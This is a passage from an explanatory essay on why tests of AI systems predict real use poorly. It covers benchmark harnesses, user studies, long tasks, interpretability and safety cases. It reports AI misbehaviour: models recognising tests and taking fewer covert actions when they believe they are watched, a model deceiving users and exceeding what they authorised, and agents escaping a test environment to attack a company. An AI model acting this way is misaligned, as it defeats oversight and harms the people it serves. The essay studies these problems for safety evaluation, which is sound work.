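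ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. The two runs also differed in reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before acting, so a fair comparison of the harnesses has to hold that setting fixed.

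| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort, changing the harness alone raised the score by about 36 percentage points. This is close to Mill's method of difference, but the adapter changed two things, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already named the same two features in July and reported their effect on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the explanation is not just an excuse invented for a low score.

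The table also shows that the effect of one circumstance can depend on another. Someone who had used only the Standard harness would conclude that reasoning effort matters a great deal to the score, but with the adapter it makes almost no difference.

Both scores depend on the harness used. The Standard harness lets ARC Prize compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the adapter shows what this model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is a mistake. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's earlier coverage had set the 99.9 per cent beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. A business that wants to know how the model will do in its own software has to test it there. ARC Prize says that its games have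 fixed rules and definite goals, and so do not represent the complexity of the real world.

### What tests miss about use

The circumstances in which an AI system is deployed also include the people who use it. In 2025 Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford reported an experiment in which 1,298 people in Britain read descriptions of medical problems and decided what might be wrong and what to do. Three language models given the descriptions directly named a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time. People who consulted the same models named one at most about 35 per cent of the time, no better than a control group who used whatever method they liked.

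The models had the medical knowledge, but some people left out important symptoms and others didn't act on a correct suggestion. Tests in which another language model played the patient did not predict these failures. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better, but a higher score on medical questions would not by itself show that they do.

The length of a task can also matter. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company had trained to work on difficult problems for a long time. During limited internal use, staff saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had not captured, and OpenAI suspended access while it built new tests and closer monitoring.

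Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance of taking an unwanted action at each step. A 20-step test will reveal the action only about once in 500 runs, but in a 5,000-step task there is a 39 per cent chance that it will happen at least once. This difference comes entirely from the number of steps. In practice, the chance per step may also rise as the model meets obstacles that short tests never include.

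New tests based on failures seen in use are better than the old ones, but they cover only the circumstances of those failures. OpenAI could discover the problem in limited use because a few employees were watching closely. If a failure does serious harm the first time it occurs, discovering it in use is too late to prevent that harm.

### Being tested as a circumstance

A restaurant that cleans its kitchen before every announced inspection may pass a hundred of them. The hundredth pass adds very little evidence about the kitchen on ordinary days, because all the inspections share a circumstance, advance notice, that is missing on those days. An AI model's tests can have the same weakness if they contain signs that they are tests and the model's behaviour depends on those signs, whether or not the model is conscious of them.

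Models can often distinguish tests from real use. In May 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave several models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from each. Given one of each picked at random, the best model would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with about 92 per cent for the human judges.

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a London organisation that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, reported evidence that test results can change when a model recognises that it may be being tested. They had trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information. Across a wide range of tests, the rate of such actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, the model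 took fewer covert actions if the reasoning treated the situation as a test, and more if it did not.

The training may therefore have worked less well than the fall to 0.4 per cent suggests. The researchers could not say how much of the improvement would carry over to situations the model took to be real.

Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests but recognises 90 per cent of them as tests, and behaves differently when it does. Only the other 300 are evidence about situations it takes to be real, so the upper limit on its failure rate in those situations is 1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. If it recognises every test, the results set no limit. Testers can't work out how many tests it recognised just by counting those where it mentions being tested, because it may respond to the signs of a test without mentioning them.

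The problem has affected later evaluations. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025, it reported that some kinds of misbehaviour became more common when its researchers suppressed the model's internal activity associated with recognising tests. In late January 2026 Apollo tested early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and found no serious misbehaviour, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without much more work. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds at which a training run must stop.

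Testers can make the signs of a test less obvious by drawing cases at random from records of real conversations, which also has the usual advantages of random sampling. This works best for short exchanges. It is harder for a model that runs programs and sends messages, because testers would have to give it a realistic environment where it can't do real damage.

### Replacing tests with understanding

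Interpretability is the study of the computations inside AI models. If researchers understood how a model produces its behaviour, they might be able to predict what it would do in untested circumstances. Similarly, once chemists had identified vitamin C, the British navy did not need thousands more voyages to learn what prevented scurvy.

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a very small neural network added numbers modulo 113, as if on a clock with 113 hours. The network had learned to turn the numbers into angles and combine them using trigonometric identities. This explains why it gives the right answer even for pairs of numbers that nobody has tested, although there are only 12,769 pairs, so one could also test them all.

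In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues studied small networks trained to pick the largest of several numbers. Understanding a network's mechanism let them write short proofs that its average accuracy across all possible inputs could not fall below a certain level. Such a proof accounts for untested inputs, which testing only a sample cannot do. However, the networks also contained small irregularities that the researchers could not explain. The proofs had to allow for the worst combined effect of these irregularities, which weakened the guarantees.

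Large models do far more that nobody can explain. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced some of the steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered questions, including how it planned the rhymes in a poem. They said their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those, it explained only part of what the model did. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that year that interpretability might soon work like a medical scan that reveals most of a model's problems. Nanda, who by then led interpretability research at Google DeepMind, responded to such hopes by arguing that interpretability would probably not reliably detect deception, though he still thought it a valuable addition to other methods.

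Partial knowledge can still help testers. Anthropic compared the same model's behaviour on the same tests with and without one internal circumstance, the activity associated with recognising tests, which it suppressed. This required finding one relevant mechanism, which is much easier than showing that no dangerous mechanism exists. TeGenero had also understood part of a mechanism correctly, but a part it had not examined harmed its London volunteers.

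Littlewood and Strigini also objected that a mathematical proof of software applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that this description may leave out something that matters. Even a complete account of a medical chatbot's internal workings would not include a symptom that the patient forgot to mention.

### Safety cases

Engineers who can't rely on one kind of evidence often combine several in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In 2024 Anthropic outlined parts of such arguments for future AI models. It thought that proving mathematically that a model would be safe in the real world was probably infeasible, but that a safety case should at least set out an argument others could check, ideally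 with a limit on the probability of catastrophe.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents, called safety cases, before continuing to train their most advanced models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. The guidelines cover training tasks, tests of the model's behaviour, barriers to contain the model, monitoring and incident investigation. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its own process, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

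Writing such a case is useful because it makes the inference from tests to use explicit. A company that claims its chatbot is safe because it passed 3,000 tests has to explain why those tests represent how its customers will use it, and a critic can ask about the language the tests left out. The case may also draw on knowledge of how the model works, how its developers trained it and how it has behaved in limited use.

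OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and accepted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each level of capability brings new complexity. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the guidelines but worried about their reliance on listing risks, and did not think following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. His worry resembles Whewell's objection to Mill, and is hardest to answer for a model that can do things no earlier model could.

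A good record with earlier models is limited evidence that the next one will be reliable. Littlewood and Strigini considered a company whose methods have produced ten reliable products in a row. By Laplace's rule, the next has only an 11 in 12 chance of being reliable, assuming it is the same sort of product.

Combining several checks can also give false confidence. Suppose a test, a monitor and an interpretability tool each miss 10 per cent of dangerous faults. If they miss them independently, all three will miss only one fault in a thousand. But if 5 per cent of faults are so unfamiliar that none of the checks was designed to find them, and all three miss them, then at least 5 per cent get through, fifty times as many. Littlewood and Strigini described this effect in software, where versions of a program written by separate teams still tended to fail on the same difficult inputs.

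Outside assessors may help if they look for different things. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of the four, Goodfire, will study what happens inside the models. Apollo will examine, among other claims, whether models have tried to subvert their developers' intentions during real internal use, a check that does not depend on making a test look real.

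Tests remain much better at showing that a model is unsafe than at showing that it is safe. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after internal tests showed that it deceived users more often than its predecessor and went beyond what they had authorised. OpenAI could conclude that the model was not ready without knowing how well those tests represented all future use.

A developer can also reduce the untested share of use by restricting what people can do with a system. If the chatbot company blocks untested languages, so that only one conversation in a thousand falls outside the tested conditions, 3,000 clean tests give a limit of about 0.2 per cent instead of 10 per cent. The company then has to show in its safety case that the restriction works, which may be easier than predicting everything the chatbot might do without it. But restrictions can fail. In July 2026,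 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be confined to a test environment attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on confinement alone.
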